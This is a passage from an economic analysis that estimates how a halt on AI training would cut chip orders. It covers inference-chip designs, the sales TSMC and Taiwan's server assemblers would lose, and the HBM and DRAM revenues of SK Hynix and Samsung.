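If inference grew by less than 30%, nobody would need a new chip all year. If inference kept its old pace, the fall in purchases would shrink to 23% in the second year. But if it only doubled each year, spending in the first year would be about $60 for every $100 spent in 2026, and purchases in the second year would still be 54% below plan.

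A halt might slow the growth of inference because the models would stop improving. Demand has grown fastest for coding and for agents that carry out long tasks, and both became useful through successive new models. A company that found the 2026 models not quite reliable enough for its accounts department would not get a better one in 2027. But many firms have barely begun to use the existing models, and rebuilding a business process around one takes time, so adoption alone could sustain growth for a year or two. Growth seems unlikely to continue at 2.4-fold for much longer than that, though the same may be true without a halt.

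Investors in AI hardware mostly expected demand to hold up when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) quotes Billy Leung of Global X Management as saying that pacing "does not really change the money being spent on chips, power and infrastructure". He added that if adoption kept growing while new capability arrived a little more slowly, companies would find it easier to shift from building to making money from what they had already built. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because a data-centre owner who stops building and rents out existing capacity may be better off but also stops ordering chips.

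Memory makers reported no cancellations after Amodei's essay. 박 (2026), in *AI CEO들 "속도조절" 외치는데…반도체 현장은 "물량 더 달라*, quotes an industry source in South Korea who said that customers kept asking for more, and argues, reasonably, that slower progress on new models need not reduce the use of existing ones. Continued orders are weak evidence about the effect of a halt, because Amodei had asked the industry to slow down but nobody had yet been forced to, and customers who expect to keep training will keep ordering chips.

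A loss of confidence could also reduce chip orders by making them harder to finance. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (the cash from operations left after capital spending) was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for all but Microsoft. These four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. If investors decided that a halt had limited what AI could earn, borrowing would become more expensive just as the case for expansion weakened.

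The largest buyers could survive that. Bank of America forecasts that in 2027 they will spend $163 billion more than they take in, so about $1 trillion would come from their own operations, before dividends and share buybacks. Smaller cloud companies, some of which Microsoft relies on for capacity, are more exposed. According to UDN, investors already worried in October that rising interest rates would make these companies' borrowing too expensive and that lenders might start to withdraw.

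### Which case is nearest

Based on spending plans, the market in late 2026 is much closer to g = 2.4 than to 1.5, so a halt imposed soon would be unlikely to eliminate a full year's orders on its own. If inference kept its pace, orders would probably fall by between about 25% and 40% in the first year. The fall would be near 25% only if there is a real backlog of inference customers, and near 40% if laboratories account for most of the present shortage.

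A fall of 60% is also plausible, and would happen if growth in inference slowed to a doubling in a year. Such a slowdown is more likely in the second year, when the backlog has gone and the newest model on sale is more than a year old, than in the first months, while customers are still queueing for chips.

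## Which chips an inference-only market would buy

A halt would change which chips data centres order, as well as how many. Nvidia's main AI processors need both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, but some chips built only for inference need neither. If buyers switched to those, South Korea could lose memory sales even with total spending on AI chips unchanged.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

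A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. The chip fetches each parameter from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens, so the main limit on speed is how fast the chip can do arithmetic. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip fetches the parameters again for every token, so the main limit is memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, finds that in the Chinese model Qwen3, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

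The chip also stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation, so that it need not compute them again. This store is the key-value cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size:

Cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 is for the key and value stored for each token, and the last is because each number takes two bytes. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so each token takes about 0.33 MB. A conversation of 4,096 tokens needs 1.3 GB, and one of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel, needs 42.9 GB. The model's 70 billion parameters take another 140 GB, which all the conversations on a chip can share.

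Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has 288 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, according to 3DTested. One Rubin could therefore hold this model and either about 110 short conversations or only three long ones. Reading the model's 140 GB of parameters takes 6.4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes a small fraction of a millisecond. Serving many users together helps, because one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them, but the chip must also read each user's separate cache.

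Training needs more memory than inference to hold each copy of the model. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, the adjustments to them and a running record of past adjustments, or 1.1 TB for a 70-billion-parameter model. Inference on the same model uses more than that when it handles 23 long conversations at once. A data centre that stopped training would therefore have no obvious reason to buy chips with less HBM, though this does not prove that the world's inference needs more HBM than its training.

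Software could reduce the need for memory. Patel and Singh describe a method that compresses each parameter to three or four bits and takes only a few GPU-hours for a model with 175 billion parameters. At four bits, the 140 GB would shrink to 35 GB. A training-only halt would allow this compression. Some newer model designs shrink the cache to about a tenth of its size in the original design, but developers normally adopt these designs before training, so a halt would keep them out of new frontier models.

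### What each design takes from the exporters

| Design | Main use | Processor | Memory | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | Training and inference | TSMC | 8 stacks of HBM | Yes |
| Google Ironwood, Amazon Trainium3 | Training and inference | TSMC | HBM | Yes |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX | Prefill | TSMC | GDDR7, a cheaper graphics memory | Little or none |
| Groq 3 LPU | Decode, beside GPUs | Samsung | 500 MB on the processor | None |
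| LP40, planned successor to Groq 3 | Decode, beside GPUs | TSMC | DRAM from SK Hynix | Yes |

All of these processors need Dutch machines and Japanese materials, so which ones buyers choose matters much less to the Netherlands and Japan than to Taiwan and South Korea.

Google's and Amazon's chips would probably gain from a halt. Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips do best on stable, high-volume work, while GPUs are more flexible. Work becomes more stable when no new frontier models appear. This shift might even help the exporters. Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue as gross profit in the quarter to October 2026, so about $25 of every $100 customers spent went on making the products. If Google and its design partners kept $50 of every $100 (an invented figure), the same budget would pay for twice as much manufacturing.

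A more specialised approach is to give each phase of inference its own chip. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that prefill and decode often run on different servers already. They add that designers would like to avoid HBM because its price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory became cheaper until the shortage of 2026.

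The Rubin CPX, which Nvidia announced in 2025 for prefill, has no HBM, so it has little need for CoWoS to join memory stacks to the processor. A halt would weaken the case for such a chip, because GPUs released from training would have plenty of spare computing capacity to process prompts. Nvidia may have lost interest in the CPX anyway. 3DTested's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) reports that the Groq chip displaced one of Nvidia's own, probably the CPX, which is missing from the seven chips that Nvidia listed for the Rubin platform in March 2026.

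A chip made only for decode would instead use more HBM for each unit of arithmetic. In simulations for *SPAD* (2025), a design for separate prefill and decode chips, removing half of an H100's computing cores made decode only 22% slower. The proposed decode chip therefore keeps the H100's HBM but has a smaller processor. If manufacturers followed this design, South Korea would get a larger share of each chip's cost and TSMC's wafer business would get a smaller one.

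Another possibility is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory in the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack could hold 512 GB, against 48 GB for a comparable HBM stack. Flash wears out with frequent writes, so it cannot replace the HBM that holds the cache, but it could hold parameters that rarely change. It would be especially useful during a halt, since companies would run the same models for years. SK Hynix is helping to develop it, so South Korea might recover some of the revenue lost on HBM.

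### Nvidia's Groq deal

Groq, an American start-up, built its language processing unit (LPU) around SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself. In December 2025, Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology non-exclusively to Nvidia, and that its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff would move there. Groq would remain an independent company, although the effect was similar to Nvidia buying it.

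The price usually quoted for Nvidia's deal with Groq is $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report records $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The other $3 billion was Nvidia stock for the engineers who moved, according to a lawsuit covered in Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. In that lawsuit, two former engineers are suing Groq's old board and Ross, alleging that the deal kept billions from other shareholders. Groq has reportedly stopped designing chips and now runs a cloud business that plans to use the Nvidia racks based on Groq's technology.

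Nvidia (2026) presented those racks, called Groq 3 LPX, in March. In August, Nvidia (2026) announced that they were in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to adopt them. Samsung's foundry makes all the LPUs, according to *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객* (Kwon, 2026). *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3* (Wang, 2026) puts the volume at about 10,000 wafers a month, rising above 15,000 in 2027.

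The order helps a foundry that had struggled to find customers for its advanced processes. Some of it may not count as a Korean export, because Groq had intended to make the previous version at Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas.

The LPU is a poor substitute for HBM for storing large models. Nvidia rates its SRAM at 150 terabytes per second, nearly seven times the bandwidth of a Rubin's HBM, but each LPU holds only 500 MB. The 140 GB model from the example would fill 280 LPUs, more than a whole LPX rack, but only about half the memory of a single Rubin. The LPU is also close to the largest size that chipmaking machines can print, so only about 60 fit on a wafer, and storing the model would take nearly five wafers.

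Nvidia therefore sells the racks as a companion to its GPUs. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, judge LPUs alone uneconomical for serving many users, although customers may pay a premium for their speed. The GPUs keep the caches in HBM and do the work that depends on those caches, while the LPUs do other calculations in decode. Each rack can also hold up to 8 TB of ordinary DRAM.

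Patel and colleagues see the LPU's lack of HBM and TSMC silicon as an advantage for Nvidia, which can sell LPUs without using its scarce supplies of either. LPUs may avoid the usual suppliers for only one generation. They expect the LP40 to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process and advanced packaging, and report that Groq originally planned for SK Hynix to supply DRAM to stack on the processor.

### How much of the market is already specialised

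Deloitte predicted that sales of inference-optimised chips would exceed $50 billion in 2026, up from over $20 billion in 2025, compared with $200 billion or more for general AI chips. Those inference-optimised sales, about a fifth of the market, may include chips that use HBM, since Deloitte's list of companies with such chips includes Google and Amazon, whose main AI chips use HBM and can also train models. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or a Google TPU solely for language-model inference.

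The dollar amounts are also out of date. Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) gives data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the three months to July, and revenue rose to $107.6 billion in the next quarter. The total for those six months, $196.6 billion, nearly equals Deloitte's minimum for general chips over the whole year, although Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment and other processors.

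Nvidia seems to expect to need a lot of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. Nvidia signed those contracts while its customers were still training models, so they are weak evidence of what it would order after a halt.

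### What training needs and inference can do without

In a large training run, each group of chips processes its own share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups must combine their results before the next step, so one slow group can hold up the others. Deloitte notes that the failure of a key component can destroy the work done so far. Most developers have therefore put the whole cluster in one building or on one campus, with very fast connections throughout.

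Answering a request with a large model also takes several chips working together, but not the whole data centre. Ma and Patterson explain that chips often exchange small messages during decode, so short delays matter more than high bandwidth. Without training, buyers could spend less on the switches and optical links that join thousands of racks, but they would still pay for fast connections within and between nearby racks. Some of the lost sales would be Taiwan's, because TSMC makes switch chips and other firms there assemble the equipment.

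Other equipment would hold up better. Nvidia sells racks of 256 ordinary processors (CPUs) to run the test environments for reinforcement learning, but AI agents use the same racks to carry out tasks for customers. Nvidia also sells storage racks for key-value caches that no longer fit beside the GPU. More long conversations would increase sales of these storage racks, and Samsung and SK Hynix both make flash memory for storage.

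### Who would gain from the change in mix

If total purchases stayed the same, the memory makers would probably gain a little. Data centres could process prompts on their many former training GPUs, so new purchases could concentrate on decode, where memory bandwidth is scarce. Most hardware that provides this bandwidth at a reasonable cost uses HBM. The main risk for South Korea is a larger shift to chips without HBM. If those chips took a tenth of the spending that now goes to GPUs, HBM orders would fall by roughly a tenth.

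The change in the mix of chips would leave Taiwan about even. TSMC makes both Nvidia's GPUs and the custom chips that might replace some of them, and its packaging lines would stay busy as long as buyers wanted HBM. It would lose some wafer orders to Samsung or to decode chips with smaller processors, and might gain from custom chips whose designers take a smaller profit. These shifts look small beside the likely fall of 25 to 40% in total orders in the first year.

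### Demand for monitored chips

An agreement could also create orders by making existing chips obsolete. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would mostly avoid this, because inspectors would monitor existing chips where they are. The "hardwired pause" described in Mint would instead replace them with inference-only chips.

The extra orders would depend on how quickly owners had to replace the old chips. In the middle case from the order calculation, the world would have bought 1.4 times its existing stock during the year, and the halt cuts those purchases by 39%. Replacing a fifth of the old stock each year would add 0.2 / 1.4, or 14% of planned purchases:

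| Time allowed to replace the old stock | Extra orders, as a share of the plan | First-year fall after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14% | 25% |
| 3 years | 24% | 16% |
| 2 years | 36% | 4% |

A two-year deadline would thus cancel nearly all of the first-year loss, and the factories built for the boom could supply the chips. Exporters would have a strong reason to prefer such an agreement, but owners of the old chips would have as much reason to oppose it unless somebody paid them for the hardware they had to scrap.

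The table also assumes the new chips are ready on the first day. The Groq 3 appears to have been on Groq's published plans in August 2023, and it reached full production only three years later. If a monitored chip took as long, the replacement orders would arrive well after the steepest part of the fall.

Existing inference chips would not solve the problem. Kwon reports that the Groq 3 is relatively unsuited to training, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) puts its computing performance at about a twenty-fifth of a Rubin GPU's. But Nvidia designed it to run beside GPUs that can train models, and it could speed up the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates attempts at a task.

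## Taiwan: TSMC's sales at risk

A training-only halt would probably cost TSMC about $18 billion of sales in its first year, or 8% of revenue. Roughly a third of its revenue depends on AI, but data centres would still buy most of the AI chips they had planned to buy, and TSMC could sell some of the freed factory time to customers who make phones, PCs and ordinary servers. The loss could exceed a quarter of revenue if several things went wrong at once.

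### What TSMC sells

TSMC took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The company breaks its sales down in two ways, by what the chip is for and by manufacturing generation, or node. The two halves of this table are separate breakdowns, so the rows do not pair up:

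| Product group | Share of revenue | Node | Share of wafer revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing (HPC) | 68% | 2 nanometres | 8% |
| Smartphones | 21% | 3 nanometres | 33% |
| Connected devices | 4% | 5 nanometres | 28% |
| Cars | 4% | 7 nanometres | 10% |
| Consumer electronics | 1% | Older | 21% |

The 68% includes more than AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* calls HPC a broad and somewhat ambiguous category. It also covers PC processors, games-console chips and the ordinary processors (CPUs) in data centres. An Apple laptop chip counts as HPC, while the closely related chip in an iPhone counts as a smartphone sale.

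TSMC's sales by node don't separate out AI chips either. Heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* explains that TSMC counts Nvidia's Blackwell processors in the 5-nanometre generation. Other customers also use that node. Nvidia's newer Rubin is a 3-nanometre chip and competes with phone processors for the same production lines.

TSMC is planning for much higher output. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports a capital budget of $60–64 billion for the year and a plan to spend more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years. The company plans to open thirteen plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and its yearly capacity at 2 nanometres should more than double in 2027. According to Wallstreetcn, which published a Chinese transcript of the October earnings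 call, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect capital spending of about $75 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion.

### How much of it is AI

TSMC's quarterly accounts do not separate AI chips from the rest of HPC, but the AI share can be roughly estimated from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. At the company's gross margin of 74.8%, those products cost about $27 billion to make. TSMC shares that money with memory makers, board and cable suppliers, and assemblers.

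If TSMC receives a third of Nvidia's production costs, it gets $9 billion a quarter from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of the world's AI computing. If Google, Amazon and the other designers pay TSMC about as much for each unit of computing, TSMC's AI sales come to $15 billion a quarter, or 32% of its revenue. That share would be 24% if TSMC receives 25% of Nvidia's production costs, and 48% if it receives 50%. These figures include networking chips and the CPUs that Nvidia sells for AI, so they are closer to TSMC's total AI exposure than a count of AI processors alone would be.

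TSMC's growth gives a partial check on the AI share. HPC sales rose 68% in a year, from $18.9 billion to $31.8 billion. TSMC forecasts that sales of AI accelerators, its name for AI chips, will grow at an annual rate in the mid-to-high 50s per cent from 2024 to 2029, although its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that growth might be higher. So either AI chip sales are growing much faster than forecast, or the rest of HPC is growing very fast too. In the first case, the AI share would be closer to half than to a third.

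Some of the growth comes from CPUs. According to *駁泡沫論 魏哲家：AI需求無降溫跡象*, a report from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, TSMC leaves CPUs out of its AI forecast because it cannot tell which will go into AI servers. AI agents use a lot of CPUs, and people could keep using agents during a halt.

A third is a reasonable middle estimate, with a quarter as the low estimate and a half as the high one. TSMC's growth forecast matches the order calculation, which is based on an assumed 59% rise in spending on AI chips in 2027. A halt would therefore interrupt roughly the expansion that TSMC is preparing for.

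### Who would take the freed wafers

When an AI customer cancels wafers, TSMC loses the sale only if no other customer wants the production time. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that in October Wei said demand still far exceeded supply and customers were still raising their requests. He could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

TSMC can also move capacity between nodes, and is already doing so among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. It is converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to support 3-nanometre production. A cancelled Blackwell order could eventually make room for newer-generation phone or server chips.

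But a queue made up mostly of AI customers would shrink on the day of the halt. Wei said on the same October call that rising component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer products, so TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027. Phone makers who expect to sell fewer phones would not need extra processors, although cheaper memory might help them if a halt also freed memory factories. New customers would also need finished chip designs and would wait several months for their wafers, so some lines would stand idle at first even if they filled up later.

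In the middle case worked out below, AI customers cancel about $19 billion of wafers in a year. TSMC's phone customers and its other HPC customers would have to buy 8% more than planned to take half of those wafers, which seems possible in a shortage. In the high case, they would have to buy about 30% more to take half, which does not seem possible even in a shortage.

TSMC might have to cut prices to attract them. Its gross margin rose from 59.5% to 66.4% in the year to September 2026, even though new 2-nanometre production and factories abroad were raising its costs. According to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026), Wei said that TSMC's profitability has no upper limit but would not climb overnight. Customers have few alternatives for the most advanced chips, so they could not easily bargain by threatening to switch to a rival. Still, a 5% cut to all its prices would cost TSMC nearly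 $11 billion a year, more than it would lose on the wafers it failed to resell in the middle case.

### Packaging lines have nowhere else to go

CoWoS, the advanced packaging that joins AI processors to their memory, has few customers outside AI. UDN reports that TSMC now mass-produces CoWoS packages with a base 5.5 times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. It plans a version 14 times as large as that area for 2028, with room for up to 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Phone processors don't need packages like these because they are much smaller than a single exposure and have no high-bandwidth memory to connect.

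TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but Epoch AI estimates that it was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. TSMC told investors in July 2026 that packaging was still in short supply, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In October its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that demand for CoWoS remained strong and that TSMC would provide enough of it.

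Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) puts advanced packaging at nearly 10% of revenue. For the same call, the summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025) puts it above 10%, so 10% is close enough here. Counting all of that revenue as AI work slightly overstates the exposure, because some phone chips use other kinds of advanced packaging.

The shortage has made TSMC fairly relaxed about competitors. Intel offers a rival packaging process called EMIB, but TSMC's managers said in July that more packaging from other companies helped TSMC's wafer business, because customers who get packaging elsewhere can buy more TSMC processors. A halt would reverse this, because TSMC's packaging lines would be idle and it could have used the work that went to Intel. Wei conceded in October that competitors' offers were sometimes attractive on cost but maintained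 that CoWoS was still customers' first choice, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／先進封裝競爭升溫 魏哲家：CoWoS仍是客戶首選*.

TSMC spends 10–20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing and the masks that carry chip patterns, or $6 billion to $13 billion in 2026. Packaging is the investment most likely to become stranded capacity in a halt.

### The loss in dollars

TSMC expects sales of $52.3–54.3 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026. Four quarters at the midpoint would make $213 billion, a simple stand-in for what it would sell in a year without a halt. The rest is arithmetic on the assumptions already described, and no figure for the loss comes from TSMC or from an analyst:

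| Billions of dollars in the first year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of revenue | a quarter | a third | a half |
| Planned AI sales | 53.3 | 71.1 | 106.6 |
| – wafers | 32.0 | 49.8 | 85.3 |
| – packaging | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Fall in AI chip purchases | 25% | 39% | 60% |
| Cancelled wafers | 8.0 | 19.4 | 51.2 |
| Share resold to other customers | three-quarters | half | a tenth |
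| Wafer sales lost after resale | 2.0 | 9.7 | 46.1 |
| Packaging sales lost | 5.3 | 8.3 | 12.8 |
| **Halt loss** | **7.3** | **18.0** | **58.9** |
| Halt loss as a share of revenue | 3% | 8% | 28% |

The falls in purchases come from the order calculation, which is based on a backlog of inference customers in the low case and slower inference growth in the high case.

In the middle case, packaging brings in less than a third of planned AI sales but accounts for nearly half of the loss, because TSMC cannot resell it. In the low case, packaging accounts for most of the loss.

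The high case requires three unfavorable assumptions to hold at once. Changing only one assumption in the middle case raises the loss to $25 billion if AI is half of revenue, and to $28 billion if either purchases fall by 60% or nobody takes the freed wafers. A loss between $10 billion and $30 billion is therefore more plausible than either end of the table.

The dollar losses could be higher for two reasons. Without a halt, AI sales would probably keep growing during 2027. If they grew at 57% a year, they would average about a third more than in the last quarter of 2026, which would raise the middle estimate of the loss to $24 billion. Chip designers might also hold unsold stock when the halt began. If they used up a month's supply before ordering more, TSMC would lose another twelfth of its planned AI sales, or about $6 billion before any resale.

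TSMC would lose less in the second year. Once the old training chips were all in use for inference, chip purchases would run 23% below plan, and the same calculation gives a loss of about $11 billion, or 5% of revenue.

TSMC's profit would fall by a larger percentage than its sales. Most of its costs are for factories and machines that it has already paid for, and it would save little by leaving them idle. Operating profit is 58.7% of revenue, or about $125 billion a year at the rate used here. If none of its costs fell, losing $18 billion in sales would cut operating profit by 14%. The company could bear this loss, as it held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and in the third quarter its operations brought in about twice what it spent on plant and equipment.

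### The companies that build the servers

Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and other Taiwanese manufacturers put AI chips into servers, and their sales could fall by far more dollars than TSMC's. An assembler cannot resell a data centre's cancelled AI rack to a phone company, although it might use some of the workers and floor space to build ordinary servers.

Nvidia's data-centre sales were running at about $430 billion a year in the autumn of 2026, and nearly all of that hardware passes through an assembler. If purchases fell by 39%, servers containing about $168 billion of Nvidia products would not be built. That is more than nine times TSMC's loss, and much of it would disappear from Taiwan's export figures.

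The assemblers keep very little of that money, because most of a server's price goes to Nvidia, the memory makers and TSMC. Assembly has thin margins, so this estimate uses an invented figure of $5 of value added (wages, profit and wear on equipment) for every $100 of sales. At that rate, the assemblers' value added on the $168 billion is about $8 billion, some of it earned at plants in Mexico and the United States. TSMC's operating profit alone is nearly $59 of every $100 it sells, and its value added is higher still because it includes wages and wear on its machines.

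Because a server's price already includes TSMC's chips, the total for Taiwan adds to TSMC's lost sales only what the assemblers would have kept:

| Billions of dollars in the first year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's lost sales | 7 | 18 | 59 |
| Assemblers' lost value added | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Taiwan's corporate halt loss | 13 | 26 | 72 |

The assemblers' line leaves out servers built around Google's and Amazon's chips, which lowers it, and assumes Taiwanese firms build every Nvidia server, which raises it. The total also omits smaller suppliers such as the packaging firm ASE.

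A cancelled order could still hurt an assembler badly. It may have to buy expensive parts before the customer pays for the finished rack, and a 5% margin leaves little room to absorb losses on unsold racks. But in October Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, rejected talk of an AI bubble and said that demand was clear, according to The AZB's *Asian Chipmakers Defend AI Growth Outlook Amid Investor Concerns Over Returns*.

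### What TSMC's managers expect

In October 2026, a month after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, Wei said he saw no sign of AI demand cooling. He said AI was moving from training towards inference and agents, and argued that every approach to AI needs the most advanced chips. If he is right about the shift to inference, TSMC's losses from a training halt would be near the low end of the estimates.

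TSMC repeated the argument on 23 November, after Anthropic's newly listed shares had fallen sharply. Its statement, printed in full in 聯合新聞網's *AI市場雜音頻傳 台積電最新看法來了*, says that AI demand keeps growing and advanced capacity remains short. Wei's October remarks and the November statement both responded to investors' worries about a bubble, and neither addressed a ban on training. TSMC is in the middle of a $60 billion building programme, so it has a strong incentive to reassure investors.

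Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, was less sure. He said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that "chipmakers would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, whether because of funding costs or because laboratories were developing new models more slowly.

To check its customers' orders, TSMC sends its own staff to confirm that data centres in the United States are on schedule and will have enough electricity. This is a sensible guard against customers who order chips they cannot install, but it would give no warning of a halt, because the buildings would be finished and powered while their owners needed fewer new chips.

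## South Korea: memory makers' sales at risk

SK Hynix and Samsung would probably lose more sales in a training-only halt than TSMC, mostly because of lower prices. A reasonable middle estimate is $80 billion in the first year, or 11% of their memory sales. This estimate is much less certain than the one for TSMC because it depends on how far memory prices would fall, which nobody can calculate in advance.

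### What the two companies sell

Both companies make DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM holds the data a processor is currently using. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is one kind of DRAM. Ordinary DRAM includes the DDR5 used in servers and PCs and the low-power LPDDR used in phones. NAND flash, used mostly in solid-state drives (SSDs), keeps data when the power is off.

SK Hynix (2026) reported sales of 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion) for the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Its operating margin was 80%, up from 76% in the second quarter. Samsung's memory sales were larger, at 140.7 trillion won ($105 billion), according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*. Samsung reports profit only for its whole chip division, which earned 106.5 trillion won. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, reports that analysts think the division's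 other businesses lost money. If so, Samsung's margin on memory was at least 76%.

SK Hynix's press release does not split its sales by product. A year earlier, DRAM made up 78% of its revenue and NAND 20%, according to *Hynix Q3 2025 Earnings* (2025), which draws on the company's investor presentation. Estimates from the market researcher Counterpoint give a rough split for both companies in 2026. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026) puts the world DRAM market at nearly $200 billion for the quarter. Samsung had 38% of it and SK Hynix 29%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Subtracting their DRAM sales from their total memory sales leaves $29 billion for Samsung and $20 billion for SK Hynix, nearly all of it NAND. These amounts are consistent with the companies' shares of the NAND market, 28% and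 19% in UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*, since both imply a market of about $105 billion.

Over the year, HBM revenue almost doubled, LPDDR revenue grew almost fivefold and DDR revenue grew sixfold, while total DRAM revenue grew 4.7-fold. These rates fit together only if HBM now makes up about 4% to 14% of DRAM revenue. A reasonable middle estimate is 10%, or $20 billion a quarter.

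| Third quarter of 2026, billions of dollars | SK Hynix | Samsung (memory) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 10 | 7 |
| Other DRAM | 48 | 69 |
| NAND storage | 20 | 29 |
| Total | 78 | 105 |
| Operating margin | 80% | 76% or more |

"Other DRAM" combines memory for servers, phones and PCs. The server part is growing fast. SK Hynix shipped over 40% more server DDR5 than in the previous quarter, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026).

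The HBM row uses Counterpoint's market shares for the second quarter, 50% for SK Hynix and 33% for Samsung. Samsung had gained twelve percentage points and was the only maker whose share grew, according to *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (Shaik, 2026). The research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung's HBM revenue overtook SK Hynix's in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, but the bank Nomura still gives SK Hynix almost half the market, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). The order hardly matters for South Korea, because the two companies together sell about five-sixths of the world's HBM.

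### Fewer HBM stacks

At the third-quarter rate, the two companies sell about $68 billion of HBM a year. The middle case in the order calculation is a 39% cut in AI chip purchases. If a halt caused a cut of that size and HBM orders fell in proportion, the companies would lose about $27 billion in annual sales.

The memory makers might not lose that much, because HBM is so scarce. SK Hynix told investors in October that customers were asking for more than twice as much as it could supply. Taken literally, requests could fall by 39% and still exceed supply by a fifth. But customers often ask for more than they need when a supplier is rationing, so some of the requests would disappear once the shortage eased.

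Customers might also put more memory on each AI processor. 이 (2026), in *[컨콜] SK하이닉스 "HBM 적층 단수 하향, 주문이 공급 2배 상회 영향*, reports that some have been switching from stacks of twelve DRAM chips to stacks of eight to spread a limited supply across more processors. If HBM became easier to get, they could go back to twelve, which takes 50% more DRAM chips per stack.

If HBM orders fell, the makers could use the same wafers for ordinary DRAM, and at first they might not lose any money. Ordinary DRAM prices rose far more than HBM prices in the second quarter, and SK Hynix lost market share because it had put so much of its production into HBM, according to 钛媒体's *机构：美光DRAM市场份额紧追SK海力士，位列第三*. SK Hynix expects the profitability gap between the two products to narrow in 2027, when newly negotiated HBM prices take effect. For now, a factory might even earn more by moving one wafer from HBM to server memory,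 but if every factory did this at once, the price of server memory would drop.

### Lower prices for the rest

Suppose HBM takes 20 of every 100 DRAM wafers (an invented figure). A 39% fall in HBM orders would free about 8 of those 20. If the makers used all 8 for ordinary DRAM, its supply would rise from 80 wafers to 88, or 10%. SK Hynix expects limited supply to hold DRAM market growth to about 25% in 2027, so the halt would quickly release the equivalent of about five months' growth.

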